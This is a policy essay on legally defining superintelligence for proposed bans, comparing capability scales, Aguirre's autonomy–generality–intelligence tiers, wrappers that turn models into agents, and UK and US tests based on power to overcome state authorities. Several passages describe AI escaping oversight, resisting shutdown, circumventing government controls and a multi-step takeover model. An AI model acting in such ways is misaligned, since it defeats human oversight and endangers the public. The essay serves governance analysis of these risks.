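In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to replace the single word "human" with a scale. They graded AI systems by performance and, separately, by whether they were narrow or general. A general system can do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Level 0, below the five levels in the table, is for software that is not AI, such as a calculator.

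| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold | None |

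Morris and colleagues used "skilled adults" to mean people who have the relevant skill, so they would compare a system that writes English with fluent writers of English. A general system reaches a level if it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks, even if it is much better or worse on the rest. They thought level 2 was closest to what many people mean by AGI. On this scale, the sponsors' summary would ban general systems from about level 2 if "human" means a typical skilled adult. The institute's press release corresponds to level 5, and its petition is stricter still.

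The grid is attractive to a drafter because the phrase "general, level 4" specifies both a population and a percentile. But it does not include the list of tasks, which Morris and colleagues left for later work. It also does not measure how far a system is ahead of people. A system slightly better than the best human and one a thousand times better are both at level 5, although only the second resembles what most campaigners fear.

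In a House of Lords debate on 29 January 2026 (*Superintelligent AI Debate*), Lord Tarassenko said the grid contained the best definition of superintelligence, which he equated with level 5. He still placed general AI at level 1, where Morris and colleagues had put ChatGPT in 2023, but expected the next generation of leading models to reach what he called "general AGI". He wanted the government to consult on regulating general AGI and on giving the AI Security Institute, which tests models by voluntary agreement, legal powers to compel access. He did not propose banning level 5, and thought a moratorium would be unenforceable.

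Tarassenko also called AlphaFold "narrow ASI", because the grid allows a system to be superhuman at a single task. A statute that banned "ASI" without specifying "general" could therefore ban AlphaFold. The debate also suggests that the grid leaves a lot of room for disagreement. Within eight months of a well-informed peer placing general AI at level 1, the president of OpenAI was suggesting that a product might be AGI. Under the summary's wording, the difference between those two judgments could decide whether the product violated criminal law.

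### Uneven ability in November 2026

A comparison with humans would be simpler if AI improved at every task at the same pace. In 2023, Morris and colleagues listed mathematics among the subjects in which leading language models were still at level 1. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Mathematicians had been trying to prove this conjecture about prime numbers since 1859. The proof was in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

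Three days earlier, Epoch AI, which studies AI progress, had published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). The group gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

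The two results are not a controlled comparison. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account that he guided the approach until Claude outpaced him near the end. Epoch AI is a single employer with its own standards for good work. Even so, the results would cause problems under any of the four wordings. Under the petition's definition, Epoch's result would be strong evidence for the defence, because a system that cannot do the work of one research group's staff does not outperform all humans at essentially all tasks. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis would hardly affect the verdict, since it would count as success at one task, however important. If the law used an average score instead of a count, an enormous lead in mathematics could offset failures elsewhere, and the law might then prohibit a system much like a narrow one.

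Epoch's details also show that the result depends heavily on the baseline. Two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre, so they would "match" humans at that task if the law used contractors as the baseline, but not if it used Epoch's employees. The choice of tasks had a similar effect. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks, but on the real work Astra averaged 65% against the staff standard, 17 points below Fable, so Fable would cross a 75% threshold and Astra would not.

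### Vague edges and clear cases

A defender of these definitions can argue that much good law is also vague at the edges. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the standard example in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958). A rule that bans vehicles from a park plainly covers cars, and it is useful even if nobody is sure whether it covers roller skates. Criminal law also tolerates questions of degree. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), the US Supreme Court rejected the argument that the criminal provisions of competition law were too vague because a defendant might misjudge what a jury would consider unreasonable. On this view, a court will be able to recognise a superintelligence, and a company that is unsure whether its model is too capable can build a less capable one.

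This is a good answer to the complaint that no definition can be perfectly precise. It works best for the petition's wording, under which AlphaFold, a chatbot and every other product of 2026 are clearly legal. But the clearly prohibited case is a machine that outperforms everyone at nearly everything. If such a machine is as dangerous as the petition suggests, the authorities need to act earlier, while it is still unclear whether a system is prohibited.

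The reply is weaker for the American wording, because its doubtful cases are the leading products of a large industry, while Hart's were oddities under a rule about cars. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court also rejected the idea that a vague criminal provision is valid merely because some conduct clearly falls within it. Vagueness may still suit the sponsors, since a company whose staff face up to 20 years in prison will avoid anything close to the legal line, but the company will also abandon some of the medical research that Casar hopes for.

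A definition based on human comparison is much less vague if it specifies the people, their tools, the tasks and the thresholds. For example, it could cover any system that outperforms 90% of qualified practitioners on more than half of the tasks on a published list, with the practitioners limited to software available on 1 January 2026. Inspectors could at least test whether a system meets that definition. Both thresholds would be arbitrary, as speed limits are, and the definition could still miss a system that excels at only a few dangerous skills.

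## Define the target by autonomy, generality and intelligence together

Comparing a system with humans measures how well it works, but not how independently it acts. A model that only answers questions and an agent that runs a business unsupervised could get the same score, even though the model can do damage only through its users. In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre (2025), a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposed a test that separates the two. He argued that the most acute risks come from systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. The law should therefore be stricter with those systems than with those that have only one or two of these properties.

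### What counts as strong

Aguirre defines autonomy as independence of action, generality as breadth of scope and adaptability, and intelligence as competence at cognitive tasks. He suggests reading AGI as "autonomous general intelligence". In March 2025, he thought only humans had all three to a high degree.

A system has strong autonomy if it can, or could easily be made to, carry out many-step tasks or take complex actions that matter in the real world without significant human oversight. Aguirre's examples are self-driving cars and financial trading bots, and he excludes GPT-4 and image classifiers. Strong generality requires a wide range of uses, success at tasks the system was not trained for, and a significant ability to learn new ones. GPT-4 meets this standard, but AlphaFold does not. A system has strong intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best, and a general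 system must do this across a broad range of tasks. AlphaFold and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 qualify, but GPT-4 and Apple's assistant Siri do not.

The intelligence test still compares AI with people, so a drafter who adopts it must again choose which experts and tasks to use.

### Five tiers of regulation

Aguirre would sort AI systems into five risk tiers. Tiers 0 to 3 correspond to how many of autonomy, generality and intelligence are strong in a system, and tier 4 depends on computing power. Several of the requirements involve a safety case, a documented argument with evidence that a system's risks are acceptably low.

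| Tier | Strong properties | Examples | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Siri | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | One | Auction-bidding bot (autonomy); GPT-4 (generality); AlphaFold (intelligence) | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| 2 | Two | Limited personal assistant (autonomy, generality); self-driving car (autonomy, intelligence); o3 (generality, intelligence) | Registration with a national authority | An approved safety case that bounds the risk of major harm, and independent audits |
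| 3 | All three | None in March 2025 | Official approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees the bound, plus controllability, security and a permanent kill switch |
| 4 | Above a cap on computing power | None in March 2025 | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Some of these placements are inferences from Aguirre's definitions. For example, a self-driving car belongs in tier 2 only if it drives as well as an expert.

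The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025), published a month before the essay, has the same tiers but is stricter about tier 3. A developer would have to prove mathematically that the system was controllable, including that it would never resist being turned off. Aguirre acknowledged that such proofs then worked only for quite short programs and simple properties. AI has since become far better at proving theorems, but a prover still needs an exact mathematical statement of what it means for a neural network to resist shutdown. Without that statement, the institute's tier 3 requirement would amount to a ban on AGI.

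Because regulation takes years, Aguirre would start with liability law. Companies that built or ran a system strong in all three properties would face strict liability, so victims would not have to prove fault. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. Ordinary liability would apply if a company showed that its system was weak, narrow or passive, used little computing power, or was guaranteed to be safe. These exemptions do not quite match the tiers. A passive system must be "very limited" in its ability to act without people, so an assistant that can book a flight but not manage a project might be neither passive nor strongly autonomous.

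Aguirre relied on the computing caps to stop superintelligence, and did not design the three-property test to define a crime. He wanted definitions of prohibited development to be as crisp as possible, but found hard lines more difficult to draw for AGI. He expected heavy liability and licensing to deter companies from AGI until they could make such a system controllable.

### The definition in S.2938

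The Hawley–Blumenthal bill (S.2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*) similarly defines superintelligence as AI that "exhibits, or can easily be modified to exhibit, all of the characteristics" on a list of three.

The AI must be able to make a device or program work toward broad objectives, "autonomously and effectively for long stretches of time", in "open-ended" settings. This is a demanding standard for autonomy. A trading bot is strongly autonomous by Aguirre's standard but would fail this one, because it works in one market toward one narrow goal. Pursuing broad objectives in open-ended settings also requires some generality.

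The AI must also let a device or program "match or exceed human cognitive performance" in most domains or tasks, which covers both intelligence and generality. Sanders and Casar appear to have borrowed the phrase a year later, replacing "most" with "a broad range of", but they left out the autonomy requirement. Their summary therefore covers a system that only answers questions, while S.2938 covers such a system only if someone could easily turn it into an agent.

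The last characteristic is an AI's potential to change or improve itself without help, in ways that "could plausibly circumvent human control or oversight". It is related to autonomy but goes beyond any of Aguirre's properties. Requiring it would probably exclude few systems that had the other two, since an AI that matches people at most cognitive work can presumably write software, including software for itself. But a defendant could still argue that a system lacked this potential, for example because the developer had denied the AI access to its own code.

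Words such as "potentially" and "plausibly" do less harm in S.2938 than they would in a ban, because the bill's definition of superintelligence affects only what the Department of Energy must assess and advise Congress about. The bill requires the developer of any system trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in federal testing or pay at least $1 million a day.

The bill's definition of AI itself would cause problems in a ban. It refers to technology that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for "human-defined objectives", so a defendant could argue that a system with its own goals was not AI. A court would probably answer that people set the objectives used in training, but a drafter can avoid the argument by leaving out "human-defined".

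### Where "high" begins and who decides

Each property is a matter of degree, and the sources set very different thresholds for autonomy. Aguirre's is low enough for a trading bot to meet it. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) distinguishes three levels and reserves the highest for AI that can develop its own objectives and works without responsible human oversight. If a law used that level as its threshold, an agent that worked alone for a month on a goal set by its owner might not count as highly autonomous.

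Generality is no easier to define. Aguirre counts DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero as strongly general. MuZero's learning method works for many games, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each one, and a network trained on chess plays only chess. A statute would have to specify whether generality refers to the learning method or the trained system. If it refers to the method, a chess program could need registration as a tier 2 system.

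A drafter could measure autonomy by the length of the tasks that a system finishes unaided, which depends heavily on its accuracy. If a system gets each step right with probability *p*, it completes *n* steps without a mistake with probability *pⁿ*. Aguirre points out that a system with 97% accuracy per step would complete a 20-step task only about half the time. At 99%, it would have an even chance of completing about 69 steps, and at 99.9%, about 690. A developer who set out only to make a system more intelligent by reducing its mistakes would therefore also make it much more autonomous. Aguirre accepts that pushing hard on one property tends to raise the others.

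His thresholds are too low for a ban aimed only at superintelligence. The leading agents of December 2026 already carry out long tasks in many fields, so they have strong autonomy and generality. It is arguable whether they match experts across a broad range of tasks. Their performance in mathematics suggests they do, but Epoch AI's tests on its own research work suggest they do not. If a regulator decided they did, they would be in tier 3 today. A drafter who wanted to keep them legal could define high autonomy as succeeding at least half the time on projects that take a professional team a year, high generality as covering most fields on a published list, and high intelligence as outperforming the best human teams in those fields.

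Aguirre would have consortia of companies develop the standards that define his terms, working with non-profits and government agencies. An agency, or an auditor it accredits, would then approve each company's claim to an exemption. Companies know the technology best, but they would help write the definitions that determine their own liability. S.2938 has a stricter procedure for a related term, an "advanced" AI system. The Secretary of Energy may propose a new definition, but it takes effect only if a joint resolution approving it becomes law. A ban could use the same procedure for its three thresholds and leave the choice of tests to the agency, although Congress might take years to approve a change.

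### The model and what it can become

A short program, called a wrapper, can turn a model into an agent. It runs the commands the model writes, sends back the results and repeats this until the task is finished. Aguirre noted in 2025 that developers could make language models into agents this way. He estimated a 90% likelihood that AI would reach human-level agency by combining existing methods.

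If the law judged only the model as sold, a developer could sell a general, expert-level model with little autonomy and leave customers to add the wrapper that makes it autonomous. Aguirre's definition of strong autonomy prevents this by including systems that people can "easily" make autonomous. S.2938 prevents it too. The Future of Life Institute's version of the tiers omits Aguirre's clause and gives o3 as an example of tier 2. Under Aguirre's wording, a regulator would have to find out what o3 could do inside a wrapper, and might move it to tier 3.

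For language models, the clause nearly removes autonomy from the test. A wrapper costs almost nothing compared with training a model, so it would count as an easy modification under any sensible limit. Any model with enough generality and intelligence would then count as strongly autonomous too, unless its developer had found a way to prevent it. Aguirre concedes that it may be hard to build an extremely general and capable AI that nobody can easily make autonomous. He suggests training models with limited planning ability, or building "oracles" that avoid questions about how to act. But he says regulators should assume people will remove any safeguard they can from a widely available model. An oracle's refusals should therefore help its developer in court only if the weights are secure.

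A workable statute would give developers and operators separate duties. The developer would be responsible for what the model could do inside the best wrappers available when it went on sale, and the operator for the system it actually runs. The statute could also limit what operators' systems are allowed to access, such as bank accounts, email and the command line, because an inspector can check permissions more easily than abilities. If someone later invented a much better wrapper, the developer should have to restrict access to the model but should not be guilty of a crime for having sold it.

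### Danger through advice

A model that nobody turns into an agent can still affect the world through its users. Suppose a passive system is far better than any human chemist, strategist or salesman. A user can ask it for a plan, carry out one step, report the result and ask what to do next. The user then does a wrapper's job, but more slowly. *Tools versus agents* adds that a tool AI might have kept fragmentary goals from its development and might use people to achieve them, and judges such a tool only slightly safer than a free agent. It is uncertain whether a passive system would have such goals, but a malicious user could supply them instead.

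Aguirre would permit passive oracles, so he needs an answer to this objection. On weapons, he thinks better versions of current methods for training models to refuse may well be enough, provided that developers control access and governments restrict the publication of powerful models. He would also put an expert virology system in a higher tier even if it were narrow and passive. That is sensible, but it implies that the number of strong properties can be a poor guide to danger. He is less confident about persuasion. He suggests laws on privacy and manipulation, and AI assistants with a duty of loyalty to their users, but admits that society's failure to control the same problem in social media "does not bode well".

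He concludes that tool AI is probably manageable as long as it stays about as capable as the best systems of early 2025. The leading models have since passed that level, so his conclusion does not cover them, let alone a superhuman oracle. He would rely on the computing cap to guard against such an oracle. A ban without a cap would have to cover systems with little autonomy if their generality and intelligence were high enough.

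### Three thresholds or one score

A regulator could combine autonomy, generality and intelligence into one score instead of using three separate thresholds. Suppose it grades each property from 0 to 10. One rule bans a system if all three grades are at least 7, a second if they add up to at least 21, and a third if their product is at least 343 (7 × 7 × 7). The five systems below are imaginary.

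| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence | All at least 7 | Sum at least 21 | Product at least 343 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein predictor | 1 | 1 | 10 | Legal | Legal (12) | Legal (10) |
| Self-driving lorry | 10 | 2 | 9 | Legal | Banned (21) | Legal (180) |
| Passive oracle | 2 | 10 | 10 | Legal | Banned (22) | Legal (200) |
| Restrained agent | 6 | 10 | 10 | Legal | Banned (26) | Banned (600) |
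| Office agent | 7 | 7 | 7 | Banned | Banned (21) | Banned (343) |

The rule with three thresholds bans the office agent but allows the restrained agent, which is much more capable and only slightly less autonomous. A developer could keep a very powerful system legal by holding one grade just below 7. The sum closes that gap but bans the lorry, because high grades for autonomy and intelligence make up for the lack of generality. The product falls between the two, banning everything that the three thresholds ban but nothing that the sum allows.

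The best rule depends on whether a shortage of one property limits the harm a system can do. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues that a system's effect on the world depends on its control (the actions available to it), knowledge and intelligence, and that a lack of control or knowledge limits what intelligence can achieve. If so, that favours the three thresholds or the product, since under either of them a very low grade on one property can keep a system legal. But the limit disappears if someone else supplies what is missing, as the oracle's users do when they act on its advice.

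Aguirre has not proposed a formula, but he seems to regard autonomy as the most important property. In a later essay, quoted in *Import AI 435* (Clark, 2025), he wrote that AI absorbs power from people as it becomes "more intelligent, general, and especially autonomous". A drafter could reflect this by counting autonomy twice and raising the threshold for the sum to 28. The oracle would then be legal, with 24 points, but the lorry would be further over the threshold, with 31. A minimum grade for generality works better. A law that banned systems with a sum of at least 21 and a generality grade of at least 5 would permit the lorry but prohibit the oracle and both agents.

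A combined score is harder to defend in court than separate thresholds. Adding grades makes sense only if one point of autonomy is worth the same as one point of intelligence, and no experiment can establish that. If the regulator redesigned the autonomy scale and the lorry's grade fell from 10 to 9, the lorry would become legal under the simple sum even though nothing about it had changed. Separate thresholds avoid this problem because each depends only on whether the system is above or below a stated level of one property.

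With separate thresholds, a developer can avoid a ban by staying just below one of them. Aguirre's tiers reduce this problem by keeping such developers under supervision. The restrained agent would fall into tier 2 and need registration, audits and an approved safety case. A criminal ban could provide similar supervision by requiring a licence for systems that pass two thresholds and prohibiting those that pass all three.

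## Define the target by its power to overcome human authority

A drafter can also define superintelligence by what it could do to people rather than by its intelligence. Such a law would prohibit an AI that could overpower the state and permit one that threatened nobody, regardless of how well either wrote. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) linked the British and American bills to a growing fear that powerful systems will escape human control. A definition based on power addresses that fear more directly than a comparison with human experts does.

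### Clause 3 of the UK bill

The parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg helped write the UK bill, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Clause 2 defines an AI system broadly enough to include software that adapts simply by responding to inputs. It therefore covers a finished language model whose weights no longer change. It also covers many spam filters, so clause 3 has to distinguish superintelligence from such software.

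Under clause 3 of the bill, an AI system is a superintelligence if it "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom". The damage must result from the system's ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" certain human authorities as they carry out their work. Those authorities are the armed forces, the UK government, the intelligence services and police forces.

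The five verbs set very different standards. A system would have to take over the government's role to displace it, but might only have to avoid detection, as ordinary malware does, to circumvent the police. Because the word "or" joins the verbs, a prosecutor can choose the easiest. Only the requirement of "serious" damage, a term the bill does not define, excludes minor cases. AI agents have already accessed government systems, according to the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026). Those agents circumvented someone's controls, but they would meet clause 3 only if they could seriously damage national security by overcoming one of the listed authorities.

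The list of authorities omits Parliament, the courts and election officials. If an AI could secretly rig a general election, a prosecutor would have to argue that it had the power to subvert the government or evade the police, even though the obvious victims would be the voters. The wording is also unclear about whether a system must be able to overcome all four authorities or only one. British courts normally read a plural as including the singular, so one would probably be enough, but a drafter could settle the point by writing "any of".

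According to Pinsent Masons, Sobel told MPs that a superintelligence would be able to improve itself, copy itself and resist attempts to shut it down. He compared it to a rogue power "under no one's command". Clause 3 requires none of these traits. It covers even an AI that obeys its owner perfectly, if the owner could use it to overcome the authorities. This breadth is useful if the drafter is worried about coups as well as AI escaping human control.

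The definition also covers weapons, and the prohibition applies to the armed forces because it binds the Crown. A fleet of armed drones with adaptive software could probably neutralise a police force, and clause 3 has no exception for systems under lawful command. A drafter who wanted to keep such weapons legal would have to add an exception and keep it narrow, because a general could misuse the drones.

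### Definitions that refer to humanity

The second test in the US bill protects humanity as a whole. In their early summary, Sanders and Casar applied it to systems that could carry out a plan to disempower humanity, such as by "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". That example could greatly lower the threshold, since effective propaganda might undermine one government and leave most of humanity unaffected. A defendant would reply that undermining the government counts only when it also disempowers humanity.

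Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the introduced bill covers the "destruction or disempowerment of humanity". Neither Cappelletti nor Stan mentions the US government when describing this test, so the sponsors may have dropped that reference. Adding "destruction" widens the test, because a system that could design and release a lethal pathogen might be able to kill everyone even if it couldn't govern people.

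The companion website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has a draft treaty separate from the one by Scher and colleagues. Article II of the book's treaty defines a superintelligence as any AI whose thinking is so far above the human level that it could plan to destroy humanity and succeed. This definition is narrower than clause 3 because it requires a far greater harm and requires that superhuman thinking make that harm possible.

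Article II of the treaty presumes that any AI development aims to create superintelligence if it breaks the treaty's limits and lacks authorisation from the treaty's international agency. An inspector therefore has to establish only what the developer did and whether it had permission, and does not have to prove that the system meets the treaty's definition of superintelligence.

ControlAI also worked with Sobel on an amendment to a separate UK bill on cyber security. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres as a last resort in an AI emergency. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* quotes its definition of superintelligence as systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". Because the definition requires all three abilities, it excludes existing agents that have escaped their developers'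 oversight for short periods, unless they could also endanger national security and international stability.

| Draft | Harm the system could do | Further requirement |
|---|---|---|
| UK bill, clause 3 | Serious damage to UK security | Ability to overcome the listed authorities |
| US summary, second test | Disempowerment of humanity | Ability to plan and execute it |
| S.5493, second test, as reported | Destruction or disempowerment of humanity | Ability to plan and execute it |
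| Draft treaty, Article II | Destruction of humanity | Ability to plan and execute it through superhuman cognition |
| Kill-switch amendment | Harm to national security and international stability | Autonomy and the ability to escape oversight |

### Advantages over measuring intelligence

These definitions describe the harm the law is meant to prevent. Sobel has urged the government to treat superintelligence as a national security priority, and clause 3 turns that argument into a legal test. The clause also resembles the way security officials describe the risk. In a Lords debate reported by Hansard (2026), Lord Fairfax of Cameron quoted a warning from the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, about autonomous AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control".

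A definition based on power also avoids several problems with comparing AI to people. The drafter does not have to choose between the median adult and the best expert as the benchmark, or decide how many tasks count. An AI that excels at hacking and persuasion but cannot do a research assistant's job would still meet the definition if those two skills were enough to overcome the state.

The definition does not depend on a system's design, so it would still apply if a new technique replaced neural networks. It would also permit protein models with any degree of superhuman ability. AlphaFold has no means of overcoming a police force, and more accurate predictions would not give it one.

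Reason magazine objects that the US bill appears to ban systems for what they could do, whether or not they have caused harm. Criminal law already punishes people for keeping some dangerous objects that have not harmed anyone. Britain's Biological Weapons Act 1974 makes it a crime to stockpile a biological agent of a type and in a quantity that has no peaceful justification, even if nobody releases it. The stronger objection is that nobody can test a system for the power to overthrow a government the way an inspector can identify anthrax in a sealed laboratory.

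### No safe way to test for it

The only direct test of whether an AI can overcome the state is to let it try, so inspectors would have to rely on simulations and tests of separate skills. The UK bill would let inspectors operate a company's system themselves and forbid the company to watch, which should make it harder for the company to prepare the system for the test. But the bill would not give inspectors a safe way to measure the power that clause 3 describes.

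Testing a system's skills separately leaves a lot of uncertainty about whether it could carry out a whole plan. Suppose that seizing control of a country takes five steps, such as breaking into a network, obtaining money, recruiting helpers, disabling communications and preventing a counterattack. If a system would succeed at each step with probability *p*, given success at the earlier ones, it would complete the plan with probability *p*⁵. With *p* = 0.5 that is about 3%, and with *p* = 0.9 it is about 59%. Testers who knew only that *p* was between 0.5 and 0.9 would hardly know whether the plan was very unlikely to work or more likely than not to work. The system might also find a plan with fewer steps.

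A realistic simulation would have to include the defenders. The intelligence services would need to tell the testers how they detect intruders and where they are weak. The results would amount to a guide to attacking Britain. The government would not want to present that evidence in open court, but a defendant facing life imprisonment would have a strong claim to see it.

A system that meets clause 3 may be able to overcome the police and armed forces who would have to seize it, so enforcement has to begin while the system is still too weak to meet the definition. The UK bill does this by prohibiting development and restricting precursors. Article I of *If Anyone Builds It* also requires countries to prevent activities that "materially advance toward ASI", because nobody knows when further progress would produce it. In both drafts, the definition mainly explains the purpose of other rules,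 which determine what a laboratory may do day to day.

### Dependence on the world's defences

Whether a system can overcome the authorities depends on their strength as well as its own. Suppose that *a* measures a system's power to attack, *d* measures a country's power to resist, and the system counts as a superintelligence wherever *a* is greater than *d*. A system with *a* = 60 would be prohibited in a country with *d* = 50 and lawful in one with *d* = 70. If the first country raised its defences to 65, the same system would become lawful there too.

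Real defences have too many parts for a single number to describe, and they change over time. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced measures in October 2026 to protect the country from increasingly powerful AI. If the measures work, they will raise the level of ability at which clause 3 applies. The bill would have a similar effect, because it requires ministers to prepare plans for the arrival of a superintelligence and to rehearse them every six months. Cuts to police budgets, or a newly discovered flaw in government software, would lower the level.

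An operator could therefore become a criminal without doing anything new. The bill treats operating a superintelligence as a continuing offence, committed afresh each day. A company's lawful system might become unlawful overnight because somebody published a way into a police network. The statute should at least give operators time to shut down or restrict a system after officials notify them of such a change.

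If other countries copied clause 3 and substituted their own authorities, a model could be illegal in Iceland, which has no standing army, and legal in the United States. A company could then develop it in the United States and use it to attack Iceland from there. The definitions that refer to humanity avoid these national differences, but they still depend on what the world can withstand. A pathogen that could kill nearly everyone today might do far less harm in ten years if governments had better vaccines and outbreak detection by then.

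The authorities will also use AI to defend themselves. If their AI improves as fast as the systems it defends against, *a* may never exceed *d*, and clause 3 could permit machines far more capable than any person. By then the "human authorities" might depend on AI for most of their decisions. Clause 3 covers systems that can displace the government, but ministers who willingly handed over their work would probably deny that anything had damaged national security.

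A drafter could fix the comparison at a date, for instance by referring to the authorities as they were equipped on the day the Act came into force. Companies in different years would then face the same rule. But testers in 2046 would have to reconstruct the defences of 2026, and the ban might cover systems that the police of 2046 could easily stop. It would be simpler to publish a standard set of simulated defences and let Parliament approve any changes to it.

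### Narrow systems that qualify

Clause 3 does not require general intelligence. A program that does nothing but break into computers, and cannot hold a conversation, could legally qualify as a superintelligence if it were able to disable military and police communications for long enough to do serious damage.

A biological design tool is harder to classify. If it could design a pathogen that put most of the army in hospital, a prosecutor might argue that it could render the armed forces ineffective. The defence would answer that the tool only produces a design and people would have to make and release the pathogen. The bill's provisions on precursor skills require a system to act without meaningful human direction, but the defence could not rely on that requirement because clause 3 does not include it.

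The word "plan" in the American and treaty wordings excludes most narrow systems. A tool that designs pathogens on request does not plan anyone's destruction, and neither does a program that searches for software flaws. The treaty's reference to superhuman cognition may exclude a few more.

Whether narrow systems belong in the ban depends on its purpose. Someone who wants to protect the state has little reason to exempt a system that can attack it just because the system can do little else. But the public will not expect a law against superintelligence to cover narrow systems, and the makers of security software will not expect it to apply to them. A drafter could add "plan and carry out" to clause 3 and cover dangerous narrow tools in a separate offence, with its own name and lower penalties.

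### What "can" means

The verb "can" in clause 3 has at least three possible meanings. The strictest reading covers a system only if it has already overcome the authorities, in reality or in a convincing simulation. A middle reading covers a system if experts think it would probably succeed. The broadest covers any system that has a realistic possibility of success. The strictest reading would make the ban almost useless, because the proof might not come until a system had actually overcome the authorities. The broadest could cover many of the leading agents of December 2026, since few experts could rule out every way a thousand of them might do serious damage.

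The number of attempts matters too. A system with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, if the attempts are independent and the defenders learn nothing from the failures. Most defenders would learn something, so the true figure would be lower. Still, a system that is unlikely to overcome the state on any given day might be more likely than not to do so within a year.

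The drafter also has to decide what resources to assume the model has. A model on an isolated computer can do nothing to the police, but the same model might do a great deal with internet access, a bank account and human accomplices. Another decision is whether a model "can" do something that its developer has trained it to refuse. The summary of the US bill mentions systems that someone could easily modify only in the first test, which compares AI with humans. A company could therefore argue that the second test applies to its model as sold, with its trained refusals in place.

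A more exact clause would state the conditions. It could cover any system that would have at least a 1% chance of overcoming a listed authority within a year if someone directed it to try, gave it the resources of a large criminal organisation and removed every safeguard that a user could remove. The 1% threshold is arbitrary, and experts would disagree about the estimate. But they would be estimating the same thing, and a court could ask how they reached their answers.

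### The British government's reasons

The government's published objections are more about banning superintelligence than about clause 3. Figueiredo reported that the government declined to back Sobel's bill, saying a ban was not the "right approach".

Before the bill, the minister Kanishka Narayan acknowledged in a written answer "considerable debate and uncertainty" about AGI and superintelligence, but thought that the government had to take the possibility seriously (Narayan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*). An answer in the Lords the next month said that both the definition of superintelligence and whether it is achievable were still being debated (Hansard, *Superintelligent AI* (2026)). Clause 3 partly avoids that debate, because a court can consider whether a machine could overcome the police without deciding what superintelligence is in general.

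The UK government rejected an emergency kill switch in September 2026. It argued that blocking dangerous models inside Britain would achieve little if the same models remained available elsewhere or foreign companies built their own, according to a BBC report relayed by Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026).

That objection also applies to Sobel's bill. Under ControlAI's text, nobody commits an offence solely through activities wholly outside the United Kingdom, so a foreign laboratory could build a machine able to overcome the British state without breaking the ban. To address this, the bill would require ministers to seek a worldwide prohibition. Until they obtained one, the ban would still apply to laboratories in Britain, including Google DeepMind, which is headquartered in London.

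## Write the exemption for narrow and tool AI

Supporters of a ban usually promise that it would spare most AI. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, said in December 2025 that countries could prohibit superintelligence and restrict its precursors while "leaving untouched many benign specialised AI applications" (Friedman, 2025, *More Than 100 UK Lawmakers Back Call for Regulations on Advanced AI*). The group's campaign statement gives AI for science and medicine as examples. Aguirre would permit a wider range, including general systems that are no better than people.

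The words "many" and "benign" leave room for exceptions. *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, by Leahy and Alfour, sets out ControlAI's view that AI systems already in circulation are precursors to superintelligence, and lists AlphaFold among the valuable ones. Leahy and Alfour oppose a ban on precursors by one country alone, but they want an international agreement to regulate and monitor them. AlphaFold would probably stay legal under that agreement, but it could be regulated and monitored.

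Neither the UK bill nor the US summary puts such promises into law. A court would start from the text of the statute and give little weight to what a campaigner told a reporter.

### Three ways to write an exemption

Exempting a list of uses, such as medicine, translation and weather forecasting, is the easiest method to explain to voters, but it does not limit how capable the systems can be. A superintelligence that a hospital used only for diagnosis would qualify for the exemption.

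The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 permits toxic chemicals for medicine, farming, industry and other peaceful purposes, but only in types and quantities consistent with those purposes. An AI statute could likewise exempt a system only if its abilities were no broader or stronger than the listed use requires. A weather model that could also write malware would lose its exemption. The rule would work less well for translation, because translating contracts, poems and physics papers takes some knowledge of law, literature and physics.

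A statute can instead list permitted designs. It might exempt any system trained for one field that pursues no goal beyond the current request. An inspector can check much of this before the system goes on sale by examining its training data, memory and connections to other software.

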